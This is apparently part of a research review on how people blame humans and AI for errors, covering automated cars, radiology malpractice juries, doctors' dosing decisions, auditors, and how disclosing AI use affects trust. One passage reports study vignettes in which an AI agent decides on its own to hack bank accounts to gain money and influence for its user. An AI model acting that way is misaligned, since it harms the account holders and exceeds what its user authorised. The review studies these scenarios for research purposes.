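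Most of these results come from people reading short, invented cases online. Dong and Bocian, Joo, and Nyilasy and colleagues recruited through Prolific, a website that pays people to take part in research, and Longin and colleagues used a similar service run by Amazon. Joo points out that such participants are probably more comfortable with technology than most people. This could shift the results in either direction, because people who use chatbots a lot may be more forgiving of someone else who does, or may think everybody should know by now to check the output.

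Researchers also make sure that participants notice the AI. The judges in the punishment experiment had to answer three questions before each decision, including one about who had written the advice, and got a reminder if they answered any wrongly. A client, however, may never read the disclosure at the foot of the analyst's report.

Finally, none of the experiments in the table tested disclosure. Participants learned about the AI from the researchers, who presented it as a fact, or from using the app themselves. A client who hears about the chatbot from the analyst has a reason to wonder why they are being told, which the participants did not. The timing probably matters too. A note in the report from the start may look honest, but the same words may sound like an excuse after the client has lost money.

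## How much control the human seems to have had

If an analyst gives a client a wrong figure and discloses using a chatbot, the client still doesn't know whether the analyst could have caught the error. The analyst may have had an afternoon to check the figure or only ten minutes, and may have chosen it or just approved it. If blame depends mainly on perceived control, these details should matter more than the fact that AI was involved.

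Researchers have mostly tested this with cars, where a human and a machine can divide control in many ways. People generally blame someone less if they did less or had fewer chances to prevent the harm. But they still blame people who had almost no control, sometimes while recognising that those people could have done little.

### Two drivers in one car

*Drivers are blamed more than their automated cars when both make mistakes* (Awad, Levine and Bonnefon, 2020) describes five studies of cars with a main driver and a backup driver who is supposed to correct the main driver's mistakes. Either driver can be a human or a machine, and in each story the car kills a pedestrian. In some stories, the main driver is on a safe course and the backup driver wrongly swerves, so only the backup driver makes a mistake. In others, the main driver heads for the pedestrian and the backup driver fails to swerve,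 so both make mistakes.

The first study had 786 participants, who rated each driver separately from 0 to 100 for blame and for causing the death. Awad, Levine and colleagues (2018), in *Blaming humans in autonomous vehicle accidents*, an earlier version of the paper, give these averages of the two ratings:

| Main driver | Backup driver | Who made a mistake | Main driver's rating | Backup driver's rating |
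|---|---|---|---|---|
| Human | Machine | Machine only | 19 | 84 |
| Machine | Human | Human only | 16 | 87 |
| Human | Machine | Both | 78 | 53 |
| Machine | Human | Both | 57 | 73 |
| Human | Human | Both | 74 | 74 |
| Machine | Machine | Both | 68 | 69 |

When only one driver made a mistake, that driver got most of the blame, whether human or machine. When both made mistakes, the human got about 16 to 24 points more blame than the machine.

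Control doesn't easily explain that gap. Either driver could have saved the pedestrian, and participants rated the human and the machine as equally competent. Having the last chance to act also made little difference. Across the five studies, the backup driver's rating was usually within 2 points of the main driver's, after adjusting for which of them was human. The exception was the second study, where it was about 7 points lower.

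The human got more blame than the machine, but no more than human drivers got when no machine was involved. Human drivers' blame ratings were 73 or 78 when they shared the car with a machine and 74 when they shared it with another human. In the second study, the rating was 76 for a human who drove alone and 70 or 73 for one who shared the driving with a machine. The machine's rating changed much more, from 76 when it drove alone to between 49 and 60 when a human had also made a mistake.

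The gap in blame between human and machine was also much smaller in a sample of 2,000 people chosen to represent the US population. It was about 17 points in the first two studies, 11 in a later one that used realistic newspaper articles, and only 2.6 in a repeat of the newspaper study with the representative sample. Awad and colleagues point out that 33 of 40 demographic groups blamed the human more. This makes the direction of the effect credible, but 2.6 points is a weak basis for their warning that juries will tend to let car manufacturers off.

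### A machine driving alone

Franklin, Awad and Lagnado (2021), in *Blaming automated vehicles in difficult situations*, seem to have found the opposite. In two experiments, 198 and 317 people read several stories in which a car's only driver made a mistake and crashed. Each participant read only about human drivers or only about machine drivers, and those who read about machines assigned slightly more blame.

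The two sets of results conflict less than they appear to. In Awad and colleagues' study, the machine got less blame when a human in the same car had also made a mistake. In Franklin and colleagues' stories, the machine was the only driver, so there was no human to blame instead. Awad and colleagues' results for cars with one driver support this explanation, since the human and the machine both scored 76 when they failed to swerve.

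The human's apparent control doesn't explain why the machine in Franklin and colleagues' study got slightly more blame than a human. Stojilović and colleagues found that people blamed automated cars more when the details of the accident were unspecified, so people may assume worse things about a machine's crash until they learn what happened. Franklin and colleagues suggest that people may hold machine drivers to a higher standard.

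Their second experiment also provides good evidence that difficulty affects blame. Average blame was about 73 out of 100 in simple situations, 61 in unfamiliar ones, such as having to cross the central line illegally to get round a stationary vehicle, and 47 in complex ones. An analyst might likewise get less blame for an error that anyone would have struggled to spot.

But difficulty can't explain why participants blamed the machine more. They thought the same situations were harder for a machine than for a human, and they were more likely to expect the machine to make a mistake. If they had judged only by what each driver could manage, they should have blamed the machine less.

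### When the AI chooses the method

Someone who gives an AI agent a goal may never see the decision that causes the harm, as in Carro and Lagnado's story about an AI that hacks bank accounts. Besides the versions in which the user, Henry Brown, orders the hacking or only asks for money, there was a third. In it, he merely mentions that he needs funds for a political campaign, and the AI decides for itself that money would increase its influence. These are the average ratings out of 100:

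| What Henry did | Henry's foresight | Henry's blame | AI's blame |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordered the hacking | 81 | 87 | 47 |
| Asked for money | 42 | 50 | 74 |
| Mentioned his plans | 41 | 49 | 73 |

Henry's blame fell between the first two versions, which fits the claim that control matters, though his intentions also differed. Oddly, it fell no further when he had not asked the AI to do anything. Telling a chatbot about his political ambitions gave him almost no control over whether it robbed a bank, yet participants still rated his blame near the middle of the scale.

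Participants may have judged Henry partly by a standard they apply only to humans. In another experiment, Carro and Lagnado swapped the roles, so that an AI asked a human to make money and the human chose to hack the bank. The AI got about 26 points of blame, about half of what Henry got for the same request. The researchers suggest that people may assume humans keep ultimate control over AI systems, though they did not measure perceived control directly.

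Henry got less blame when the story also included the AI's developer, while the AI's ratings hardly changed. In the version where Henry ordered the hacking, the developer had learned from safety tests that the AI could attack banks but released it anyway to beat competitors. In the version where he only asked for money, the developer had skipped the tests. Henry's ratings fell most in this second version, even though it also gave participants a new reason to blame him by saying that he had left the AI unsupervised.

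Participants may have been looking for a human who could have stopped the AI, and a careless developer fits that description better than an ordinary user. Even when Henry had ordered the hacking, participants thought the developer was better able than he was to foresee it.

However, Carro and Lagnado's last experiment had a similar effect without adding a human. They described the AI as two components, a language model that planned the hacking and a tool that carried it out. Henry's blame for asking for money fell from 50 to 28, and his foresight rating from 42 to 18, although his request was the same. Participants rated each party separately, so blaming the extra component did not require them to blame Henry less. Perhaps the longer chain of events made him seem further from the harm. If so, a more technical description of an AI system could reduce the blame on its user without any change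 in the user's control.

### Approving what the machine has decided

Some organisations use AI to prepare a decision and have a person approve it. Liu and Li (2026), in *AI involvement scenarios and perceived responsibility attribution*, asked 300 adults about a legal recommendation that turned out to give too little weight to mitigating information. They rated the responsibility of the human reviewer and of the AI from 1 to 7:

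| How the work was divided | Reviewer's control | Reviewer's responsibility | AI's responsibility |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI found documents, reviewer made the recommendation | 5.07 | 5.56 | 1.99 |
| AI made a recommendation that the reviewer could check and change | 3.94 | 4.44 | 3.22 |
| AI did most of the analysis, reviewer mainly looked for procedural errors | 3.32 | 3.87 | 4.76 |

The reviewer's responsibility fell along with the reviewer's control, and the setting was much closer to the analyst's office than a car is. But as Liu and Li acknowledge, the three versions changed the AI's role, the reviewer's authority and the chances to intervene at once, so the experiment can't separate their effects. The questions about control also largely repeated what the story had just told participants. Because of incomplete records, the researchers can't say why 18 of the 318 people they recruited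 are missing from the data, or whether those people had already read a story.

Giving the machine more control seems to reduce blame less for surgeons. In the survey reported in *Autonomous surgical robotic systems and the liability dilemma*, 49 per cent of answers named the surgeon as responsible when the surgeon was the main decision-maker, and 40 per cent did when the robot made most or all of the decisions. These percentages come from different scenarios, so the comparison is rough.

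Faas and colleagues studied how much responsibility people feel when their role is to approve actions. They had 274 participants oversee a simulated delivery drone in ten short videos. Each time the drone got into trouble, participants had seven seconds to pick one of six actions or reject them all. Depending on the group, an AI left all six actions available or greyed out some of them as unsafe, leaving four, two or one. The last flight ended in a crash whatever the participant chose.

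Participants with only one available action felt less responsible than the others. They also felt they had done less to cause the crash and had understood the situation less well. Those with two actions felt about as responsible as those with six. Since nobody could have prevented the last crash, participants with one action probably felt less responsible because they seemed to have no choice, not because they had less control over the outcome.

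Participants given only one action could reject it, but that could not save the drone. Across all groups, people rejected every action in fewer than 2 per cent of decisions. Faas and colleagues call the option to reject a single action a pseudo-choice. They warn that designers may be tempted to offer such choices so that an overseer appears to have a say, and argue that a pseudo-choice is not enough to make anyone morally responsible.

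It is unclear whether participants shifted the responsibility they no longer felt to anyone else. Their ratings of the developer did not change significantly. According to the paper's abstract, their ratings of the AI did not change either, but the detailed results include a significant difference in those ratings between participants with one action and those with six.

### A manual mode nobody could use

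Observers may blame overseers more than overseers blame themselves. In *The existence of manual mode increases human blame for AI mistakes*, Arnestad, Meyers and colleagues (2024) report that people blamed a human more for an AI's mistakes when the human could in theory have taken over, even though the human lacked the time or ability to do so.

In one experiment in *The Illusion of Control* (Dinerstein, 2024), 136 Norwegians read about a fully autonomous car that swerves into traffic and severely injures two drivers. Half read that the car could only drive itself. The others read that it also had a manual mode, but that the owner had chosen to let it drive. Participants then rated the owner's moral responsibility, how much criticism and punishment the owner deserved, how angry they felt, and how liable the owner and the manufacturer were.

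Participants condemned the owner more when the car had a manual mode, and they held the manufacturer less liable, though still more liable than the owner. The same pattern appeared with a robot surgeon that mistakes an artery for a tumour, an AI radiologist that misses a cancer, and a stock-picking robot that loses a widow's fortune.

This experiment is the closest test of Elish's moral crumple zone, because a person with little real control gets more blame and the company behind the technology gets less. Unlike the accidents Elish discusses, it also has a baseline, since other participants judged the same crash in a car that nobody could have driven manually.

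The comparison is imperfect because the manual mode did more than give the owner nominal control. It also made letting the car drive a choice, and participants may have blamed the owner for choosing badly. Such blame would be hard to justify if the AI drives better than people do. In a later experiment with 454 Americans, the researchers told some participants that the AI was less likely than a human to make a mistake. Dinerstein reports that these participants still blamed the owner. When there was a manual mode, participants also saw the owner as more of a cause of the accident and found it easier to imagine the owner preventing it. Both judgments were associated with more blame.

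Arnestad and colleagues' results are compatible with the claim that blame depends on perceived control. A manual mode may increase perceived control much more than real control. If that were the whole problem, telling observers how little control the person had should solve it.

Beckers, Cavalcante Siebert and colleagues (2022), in *Drivers of partially automated vehicles are blamed for crashes*, give a reason to doubt this. They asked 250 people about Robyn, whose car drives itself for a long time and then suddenly tells her to take over. She fails to, and the car crashes. Depending on the version, Robyn has been paying attention, distracted by a podcast or the news, or daydreaming about dinner or a holiday.

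Participants understood that distraction made it harder to take over. They rated Robyn's ability to deal with the situation at about 75 out of 100 when she was attentive and 41 when she was distracted, according to a rough calculation from the published coefficients. But they held her more responsible when she was distracted, and people who thought she was less able to take over did not hold her any less responsible. They also did not shift blame to the car or its manufacturer. Participants did not excuse her even when her mind had simply wandered, which commonly happens to people who have to watch a machine but rarely have to step in.

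The participants' comments suggest an explanation. Many said that Robyn was supposed to supervise the car, or that she had accepted this duty by choosing to use it. On this view, her inability to react in time was her own fault and didn't excuse her, much as slow reactions don't excuse a drunk driver. The experiment can't separate lack of control from fault, because Robyn's distraction both reduced her control and gave people a reason to blame her. An experiment that kept her attentive and varied only how much warning the car gives would be more informative.

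In Avery's study of semi-autonomous cars, people still blamed the driver most when hardly anyone could have taken over safely. Even having no way to drive the car may not fully protect a person from blame. In Awad and colleagues' second study, the occupant of a car that only the machine could drive still got average ratings of 30 and 33 out of 100.

### What a disclosure would have to say about control

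A client who reads at the foot of the report that the analyst used AI would still have to guess what the chatbot did and what the analyst could have done about it. Judging by how people treated Henry and the owner of the car with a manual mode, the client may well overestimate how much control the analyst had.

Some firms might add that a person reviewed the AI's output, but this could work like a manual mode. Suppose the analyst had ten minutes to review forty figures and no access to the chatbot's sources. The statement would be true, but the client would probably take it to mean that the analyst could have caught the error. A fairer disclosure would include the time spent, the number of figures, and which ones the analyst had checked against a source.

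The disclosure would also need to describe who decided what. An analyst who asked the chatbot to tidy up a table played a different part in the error from one who asked it to write the market section and choose the figures. The client needs to be told this in plain terms because the wording alone may shift blame. Carro and Lagnado's last experiment suggests that the analyst might get less blame for the same work if the firm wrote "a language model planned the research and an automated agent retrieved the data" instead of "a chatbot wrote this section".

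Clients might still blame the analyst after reading an accurate account of the analyst's limits if they think the analyst, like Robyn, had accepted a duty to supervise the machine. The disclosure might therefore also have to explain who imposed that duty, and whether the analyst could have refused the tool or asked for more time. If the firm required the chatbot and set the deadline, clients would have a good reason to hold the firm responsible. None of these experiments tested such a disclosure, so it is uncertain whether clients would blame the firm.

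A fair disclosure would not always reduce the analyst's blame. If the analyst had a free afternoon and the right source to hand but didn't check the figure, an honest account of their control should leave most of the blame with them, or even increase it.

The analyst and the firm know most about how much control the analyst had, but both have reasons to leave details out of the disclosure. An analyst who had plenty of time gains nothing by mentioning it. A firm that allowed ten minutes per report would give the client grounds to blame it if it disclosed that, and the firm usually decides what the disclosure says.

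## What jurors make of professionals who used AI

A lawsuit can reveal details that a firm left out of its disclosure. The client's lawyer could ask for the analyst's chat history, and jurors would then learn whether the chatbot gave the wrong figure or the analyst changed a correct one.

Experiments with mock jurors, who judge invented lawsuits, suggest that it matters a great deal whether a professional agreed with the AI. Most of these experiments concern doctors and auditors, who can accept or reject what their software recommends. Participants generally judged these professionals more harshly for rejecting an AI's correct answer than for making the same mistake as the AI. They judged only the professional, whereas Nguyen and colleagues' mock jurors divided fault between the human and the AI.

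### A missed brain bleed

In 2025 the psychologist Michael Bernstein and colleagues published an experiment with 1,334 adults in the journal *NEJM AI*. According to AuntMinnie's *If AI finds an abnormality that a radiologist misses, who's at fault?*, 652 of them read about a radiologist who missed a brain bleed, and 682 about one who missed a cancer. In both stories the radiologist was being sued. Each participant read one of five versions and said whether the radiologist had met the duty of care. The researchers counted a "no" as siding with the patient. These are the percentages who did so:

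| What participants read about AI | Brain bleed | Cancer |
|---|---|---|
| No mention of AI | 56.3 | 65.2 |
| AI missed it too | 50.0 | 63.5 |
| AI missed it too, and is wrong about 1% of the scans it calls normal | 34.0 | 56.4 |
| AI found it | 72.9 | 78.7 |
| AI found it, but 50% of its warnings are false alarms | 48.8 | 73.1 |

Jurors sided with the patient more often when the AI had found the abnormality than when the story did not mention AI. The difference was 17 points in the brain bleed case (p = 0.01) and 13.5 points in the cancer case. By a rough calculation from the percentages, the cancer result is also unlikely to be chance.

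It is less clear whether the radiologist did better when the AI had also missed the bleed. The share siding with the patient was 6 points lower than without AI, which could easily be chance (p = 0.33). With about 130 people in each group, the result is compatible with a benefit of up to about 18 points, so it does not establish AuntMinnie's reading that the AI's miss neither helped nor harmed the radiologist. The difference in the cancer case was under 2 points, which makes a large benefit less likely.

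The radiologist made the same mistake in all five versions and used AI in four. The disclosure "the radiologist used AI" would have been true of all four, but the share of jurors siding with the patient in the brain bleed case ranged from 34 to 73 per cent across them. The two AI versions without error rates average about 61 per cent, close to the 56 per cent without AI, so a researcher who looked only at that average might conclude that AI hardly matters.

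These are individual opinions, and a jury could magnify the differences. If twelve randomly chosen participants formed a jury, the chance that at least seven would initially side with the patient is about 56 per cent without AI and 92 per cent when the AI had found the bleed. Real jurors also hear expert witnesses and argue with each other, and most malpractice claims settle out of court, as Penn State's *How AI is integrated into clinical workflow lowers medical liability perception* notes. But lawyers presumably settle with the likely verdict in mind.

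An AI's correct finding could hurt the radiologist in two ways. It suggests that a competent reader could have seen the bleed, and it means the radiologist ignored a warning. Radiologists faced the first problem long before AI. *Error and discrepancy in radiology* quotes Leonard Berlin, who observed that once someone has pointed out an abnormality, jurors can see it too and find it hard to excuse a trained specialist for missing it. The experiment can't separate these two effects. Researchers could separate them by adding a version in which the AI reads the scan only after the patient has sued. Its finding would still show that the bleed was visible, but the radiologist would have had no warning.

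### What an error rate tells a juror

Bernstein suspects that people fall into the trap of thinking that "AI is magic and gets everything perfect", so two of the versions included an error rate (Brown University, *Use of AI complicates legal liabilities for radiologists, study finds*).

The false omission rate is the share of scans the AI calls normal that actually contain the abnormality. The false discovery rate is the share of scans it flags that don't contain it. Suppose an AI checks 1,000 brain scans:

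| | Bleed | No bleed | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI flags the scan | 100 | 100 | 200 |
| AI calls the scan normal | 8 | 792 | 800 |

The false omission rate is 8 out of 800, or 1 per cent, and the false discovery rate is 100 out of 200, or 50 per cent, the same rates that Bernstein and colleagues gave participants. One AI can have both rates because bleeds are uncommon, so even a modest number of false alarms can equal the number of correct warnings.

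Telling participants either rate helped the radiologist in the brain bleed case. When the AI had also missed the bleed, telling them the false omission rate cut the share siding with the patient from 50 to 34 per cent. When the AI had found it, telling them the false discovery rate cut the share from 73 to 49 per cent, and that 49 per cent was not reliably different from the share without AI. In the cancer case the drops were 7 and 6 points, and a rough calculation suggests that either could be due to chance. Bernstein and colleagues suggest that participants may have thought the two illnesses and their outcomes differed in severity.

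The researchers think that mentioning an AI's imperfection makes people more forgiving of human error too. Participants may instead have used the AI's error rates to judge how hard the case was. If an AI that rarely misses anything missed this bleed, it was probably hard to see. If half of the AI's warnings are false, a good radiologist has to overrule many of them. Giving participants a false omission rate of 20 per cent would help to test this. On the researchers' account, participants should then be more forgiving because the AI would look less perfect, but its miss would also be weaker evidence that the bleed was hard to see.

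A patient's lawyer could use the same table to argue the opposite. The AI in the example caught 100 of 108 bleeds, or 93 per cent. A warning that is right half the time is also a very good reason to look again before giving a patient a drug that makes bleeding worse.

The rates also depend on how common the illness is. If only 54 of the 1,000 scans had bleeds and the AI were just as good at distinguishing them from the rest, about 68 per cent of its warnings would be false. A rate from a hospital with very different patients could therefore mislead jurors.

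### Reading the scan before seeing the AI's result

The same researchers then varied what the radiologist did. *Radiologist-AI workflow can be modified to reduce the risk of medical malpractice* reports an experiment in which 282 people read about a 50-year-old who arrived at an emergency department with neurological symptoms. An AI correctly flagged the brain scan as abnormal, but the radiologist saw no bleeding. The patient then received a blood thinner and suffered irreversible brain damage.

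In one version, the radiologist read the scan once, after seeing the AI's result. In the other, the radiologist read it without the AI and then with it, and reached the same wrong conclusion both times. According to AJMC's *AI Double Reads May Reduce Radiologist Malpractice Liability* (2026), participants first learned that the duty of care requires the care, skill and knowledge that radiologists ordinarily use in such circumstances.

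After the single reading, 106 of 142 participants (75 per cent) thought the radiologist had breached that duty, compared with 74 of 140 (53 per cent) after the double reading. The difference is very unlikely to be due to chance (p = 0.0002). Penn State says participants were "almost 50% more likely" to side with the patient after a single reading, but these counts give 41 per cent.

Carey, in *Can AI reduce malpractice risk for radiologists?*, compares the 53 per cent with the 56 per cent who sided with the patient in the earlier experiment without AI. This suggests that reading the scan twice removes most or all of the penalty for overruling a correct AI. But the follow-up had no group without AI, so the comparison is across two separate studies with different people.

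Carey also suggests that participants punished radiologists who seemed to rubber-stamp the AI's finding. That can't be right, because the radiologist overruled the AI in both versions. Participants may have thought that two readings showed more care, or they may have had more respect for a radiologist who formed an opinion before seeing the AI's result. The results fit either explanation, because the second version changed both the number of readings and their order. Another version, in which the radiologist reads the scan twice after seeing the AI's result, would help separate them.

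An analyst could do something similar by writing down a rough estimate before asking the chatbot, though this takes time. In AJMC's *AI, Radiology Workflow, and Liability* (2026), Bernstein describes double reading as a trade-off between reading time and legal risk that each practice has to weigh for itself.

Virtual Radiologic, an American company, avoids a full second reading of every scan. Carey reports that it runs the AI only after the radiologist has signed a report. If the AI's result differs from the report, a second radiologist reviews the case and can send it back, but the first radiologist decides whether to change the report. Jurors might respect the independent first reading. They might also be harsher on a radiologist who refused to change the report after the case was sent back, because that radiologist would have ignored a colleague as well as the AI.

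### Doctors who take or reject advice about a dose

Radiologists mostly interpret images, but other doctors also choose treatments, and an AI may recommend an unusual one. Lawyers had expected that following such advice would be legally risky, because malpractice law tends to protect doctors who provide standard care. Tobia, Nielsen and Stremitzer (2021) tested this in *When Does Physician Use of AI Increase Liability?* with a story about a woman with ovarian cancer.

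In the story, the hospital's AI recommends either the standard dose of a chemotherapy drug or one five times as high. The doctor accepts or rejects the advice, and the treatment harms the patient in every version. On a scale of 1 to 7, participants rated whether a reasonable doctor could have made the decision. The analysis covers answers that 1,356 US adults gave in March 2020.

Tacconelli, Merane and colleagues (2026), in *How Following Medical Artificial Intelligence Advice Can Mitigate Malpractice Liability*, repeated the experiment in 2023 and 2024 with 1,202 Americans, 1,358 Germans and 248 German doctors. They included doctors because German courts rely heavily on medical experts whom the court appoints, rather than on juries. Higher ratings in this table mean that the decision seemed more reasonable:

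| Dose the doctor gave | AI's advice | US public, 2020 | US public, repeat | German public | German doctors |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | Followed | 5.77 | 5.45 | 5.24 | 6.03 |
| Standard | Rejected | 4.55 | 5.03 | 4.94 | 5.79 |
| High | Followed | 5.09 | 5.16 | 4.80 | 6.07 |
| High | Rejected | 3.87 | 4.74 | 4.73 | 5.31 |

(Tacconelli and colleagues print the 6.07 as 60.07, which is evidently a slip.)

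In the 2020 results, following the AI's advice raised a doctor's rating by 1.22 points, whichever dose it recommended. That was almost twice the effect of giving the standard dose, which raised the rating by 0.68 points whether or not the AI had recommended it. A doctor who rejected the AI's unusual advice and gave the supposedly safe standard dose was rated slightly lower than one who followed the advice (4.55 versus 5.09).

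Tobia and colleagues predicted that the legal incentive to accept AI advice would grow as AI became more common, but the repeat shows no sign of this. Americans showed the same pattern, though the AI's support added only 0.42 points, about a third as much as before. The pattern did last, as Tacconelli and colleagues emphasise, but the drop in its size seems at least as important. People may have become less impressed by AI, or the drop may reflect differences in recruitment and question wording. The public's newer answers are from 2023, and jurors may think differently now.

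The AI's support changed the German public's ratings even less, by 0.30 points for the standard dose and 0.07 for the high one. German doctors were more lenient overall and rated following the AI's advice as equally reasonable for both doses. But few doctors took part and all worked at university hospitals, so they may not resemble court-appointed experts.

The original study excluded about a third of its participants, mostly for failing comprehension checks. The remaining groups ranged from 284 to 401 people, which suggests that participants failed more often in some versions than in others. This difference could have biased the comparison. Tobia and colleagues report that the results hold when they include everyone, which is reassuring.

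Every version included an AI, so the experiments can't show whether consulting one raises or lowers a doctor's legal risk compared with not having one. As Tobia and colleagues say, hospitals should not treat the results as a reason to avoid AI.

### Auditors and their software

Auditors check a company's accounts, and investors may sue them for missing a serious error. Mock-jury experiments on such cases seem to conflict on the effect of AI. Using AI counted against the auditors in Olvera, Kipp and colleagues (2020), *Audit Data Analytics and Jurors' Assessment of Auditor Negligence*, and in *The Effects of the Use of Artificial Intelligence and Task Complexity*, presented in 2022. But Libby and Witz (2024), in *Can artificial intelligence reduce the effect of independence conflicts*, found that it can help auditors who seem too close to the company they are checking. Data analytics, a related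 technology, also helped auditors in *The effects of the internal control opinion and use of audit data*.

| Study | What differed | Result | Likely reason, according to the researchers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Olvera and colleagues | AI or staff chose which exceptions to investigate | More negligence with AI, most of all without a professional standard for the technology | Stronger impressions of causation and foreseeability |
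| *The Effects of the Use of Artificial Intelligence and Task Complexity* | AI or staff carried out a procedure | More negligence verdicts with AI, especially for complex tasks | Less trust in the audit approach |
| Libby and Witz | AI or staff carried out procedures, with or without an apparent conflict of interest | The apparent conflict did less damage with AI | The auditor seemed more objective |
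| *The effects of the internal control opinion and use of audit data* | Data analytics or traditional sampling | Less negligence with analytics, if the auditors had approved the company's financial controls | Analytics suggested a better audit |

These results could all be right. Suppose jurors rate the negligence of an audit by staff at 40 out of 100 when the auditors seem independent, and at 70 when they seem too close to the company. For an audit with AI, the ratings are 55 and 60. AI then raises the negligence rating by 15 points for auditors who seem independent and lowers it by 10 for those who seem conflicted. Libby and Witz would find that an apparent conflict adds only 5 points with AI, instead of 30 without it, while a study of independent auditors would find that AI increases negligence ratings.

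The numbers are invented, but they show why audit firms should be cautious about the advice in Libby and Witz's *Artificial Intelligence in Auditing*, which presents AI as a way to limit liability. The benefit it describes comes from reducing the effect of an apparent conflict, so a firm that has avoided such conflicts may have little to gain.

Jurors' attitudes to technology can also matter more than what the auditor did. Kipp, Mauldin and Snow (2020), in *Shifting Human/Technology Agency and Auditor Legal Liability*, varied whether people or an autonomous system processed a company's transactions. When people processed them, jurors' views of the auditor's part in causing the failure depended on how much evidence the auditor had collected. When the system did, their views depended instead on how optimistic they were about technology, so an auditor who collected more evidence could not count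 on getting credit for it.

Research on older software is easier to compare with the radiology results. Lowe, Reckers and Whitecotton (2002) gave real jurors an invented lawsuit about an auditor who had a decision aid, a tool that recommends a judgement. When the aid was highly reliable, jurors held an auditor who overruled it more responsible than one who didn't use an aid, and held an auditor who followed its wrong advice less responsible than one who didn't use an aid. When the aid was unreliable, it hardly affected their judgements.

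The brain bleed results fit this surprisingly well. When the AI had also missed the bleed, that clearly helped the radiologist only if participants knew that the AI was seldom wrong about scans it called normal. Overruling the AI's warning was no longer a clear disadvantage when participants knew that half of its warnings were false. Jurors may therefore be treating AI much as they treated older tools, giving its findings more weight the more reliable they think it is.

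Judges may be harder to persuade. In an experiment reported in *The effect of using diagnostic decision aids for analytical procedures* (Anderson, Jennings and colleagues, 1995), American judges held auditors who fully used a decision aid no less liable than those without one, and they held auditors more liable for using it only partly. If modern courts react the same way, AI would give professionals a new way to be negligent without giving them much of an excuse.

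### Following the AI for legal protection

If overruling a correct AI looks worse than following a wrong one, professionals who fear a lawsuit have a reason to follow the AI against their own judgement. Grayson Baird, one of the radiology researchers, told Penn State that "the cost of disagreeing with it is too high". In Relias Media's *Artificial Intelligence Viewed Favorably by Juries, Research Suggests*, Alexander Stremitzer, who worked on both dosing studies, advises doctors to accept an AI's recommendation when in doubt, but not when they strongly believe it is wrong.

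Lawsuits make overruling an AI look riskier than it is, because people usually sue only after being harmed. A radiologist who correctly dismisses a hundred false alarms will not normally be sued over any of them, so jurors see only the warning that turned out to be right. Telling jurors the AI's false discovery rate partly corrects this by showing them how often overruling a warning is the right decision.

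Some doctors already worry about the legal risks of using AI. In *Understanding the Impact of Physicians' Legal Considerations on XAI Systems* (2025), three of ten physicians raised concerns about how AI might change the ways they limit legal risk. One was unsure how recording that they had accepted or rejected the AI's advice would affect their liability. All ten worried about relying on AI too uncritically, which could itself be negligent. In *Physician Perspectives on the Potential Benefits and Risks of Applying Artificial Intelligence*, a study about psychiatry, physicians were wary of the legal risk when their assessment differed from the AI's.

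These interviews show what doctors fear, but not whether they act on those fears. There is better evidence about auditors. In *The effects of control risk and litigation risk on decision aid reliance*, Gomaa, Hunton and Rose (2008) found that 118 audit practitioners relied more on a decision aid when the risk of a lawsuit was high. When the company's financial controls were also weak, they relied on it even more and were less confident in their own judgements. *Auditors & Decision Aids*, a talk about the same experiment, adds that the aid's recommendation was unrealistic. Those who relied on it heavily believed this would help them defend themselves in court.

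For radiologists, the best evidence comes from a small experiment by Bernstein, Atalay and colleagues (2023), reported in *Can incorrect artificial intelligence (AI) results impact radiologists*. Radiologists examined the same 90 chest X-rays in four sessions, at least a month apart, and decided whether each patient needed a follow-up scan. The first session had no AI. In the others they saw results from a supposed AI, which the researchers had actually made up. Twelve of these results were deliberately wrong. Before one session the researchers said that they would delete the AI's results, and before another that they would keep them on file. These are the error rates for the X-rays with wrong AI results:

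| Error | No AI | AI results deleted | AI results kept |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordered a follow-up for a patient without cancer | 51.4% | 80.5% | 86.0% |
| Ordered no follow-up for a patient with cancer | 2.7% | 26.7% | 33.0% |

The radiologists ordered more unnecessary follow-ups when they thought their disagreement with the AI would be on record (p = 0.03). The increase in missed cancers was not significant (p = 0.13). Bernstein and colleagues suggest that agreeing with the AI seems legally safer when its result is on file.

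But most of the increase in unnecessary follow-ups occurred even when the radiologists expected the researchers to delete the results. In that session, wrong warnings were associated with a 29-point increase, and keeping the results added only 5.5 points. That is about 2 decisions out of 40, since the analysis included five radiologists and eight false alarms. The radiologists seem to have followed the AI mainly because they believed it. Fear of being sued may matter more in a real hospital, though, since nobody could sue them over the experiment.

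Deferring to AI can harm patients. Baird points out that unnecessary tests cause patients anxiety and discomfort, and that everyone shares the cost. A false alarm about a brain bleed could also keep a stroke patient from getting a blood thinner that would have helped.

Yet doctors can also defer too little. Sánchez (2026), in *Augmentation or erosion?*, reviews a trial in which doctors scored 76 per cent on diagnostic cases with access to GPT-4 and 74 per cent without it, while GPT-4 alone scored 92 per cent. When an AI is that much better than the doctors using it, legal pressure to follow its advice could help patients. The pressure is most worrying when the doctor has information the AI lacks, such as what a patient has just said.

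Hospitals could reduce the pressure by deleting the AI's results, but an injured patient would then lose evidence that the radiologist had ignored a correct warning. It seems fairer to keep the AI's result with its error rates, the radiologist's first reading and the reasons for any disagreement. Jurors could then see why the radiologist overruled the AI, and the patient could still prove it if the radiologist had no good reason.

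## What telling people costs, apart from using AI

Jurors hear about a professional's AI use long after the harm, but an analyst who discloses it in a report tells the client before anyone knows whether the report contains errors. If the client trusts the analyst less from then on, the disclosure has hurt the analyst even if every figure is correct.

Many experiments have found this loss of trust, but few separate the effect of disclosing AI use from the effect of the client knowing about it. Those few suggest that most of the loss comes from the client knowing, and that being found out reduces trust more than disclosing does.

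### Thirteen experiments on trust

*The transparency dilemma* provides the largest body of evidence, with thirteen experiments and more than 5,000 participants. According to an article by Schilke and Reimann for the University of Arizona, the participants included students, legal analysts, hiring managers and investors. In every experiment, people had less trust in someone who disclosed using AI. Ober (2025) gives three of the results in *Disclosing AI use can backfire, research shows*. Students trusted a professor 16 per cent less when they learned the professor graded with AI. Investors trusted a firm 18 per cent less when its advertisements disclosed AI use, and clients trusted graphic designers 20 per cent less when the designers disclosed using AI.

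Glessmer (2025) notes that students in the grading experiment trusted the teacher less after hearing about AI than after hearing that a teaching assistant had done the grading. In both cases, students were told that the teacher had delegated the work, so delegation alone doesn't explain the difference.

Schilke and Reimann also tested milder disclosures. Trust still fell when the person said that AI had only proofread the work, or that a human had reviewed its output. It fell whether the disclosure was voluntary or mandatory, even though a voluntary one might earn some credit for honesty and a mandatory one might seem less like a confession.

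Like the dismissal-letter experiment, most of these comparisons combine the effect of knowing about the AI with the effect of hearing about it from the user. In the one exception, the audience already knew about the AI, and disclosure still reduced trust. This suggests that disclosure itself can do some harm, perhaps by drawing attention to something people would otherwise have ignored.

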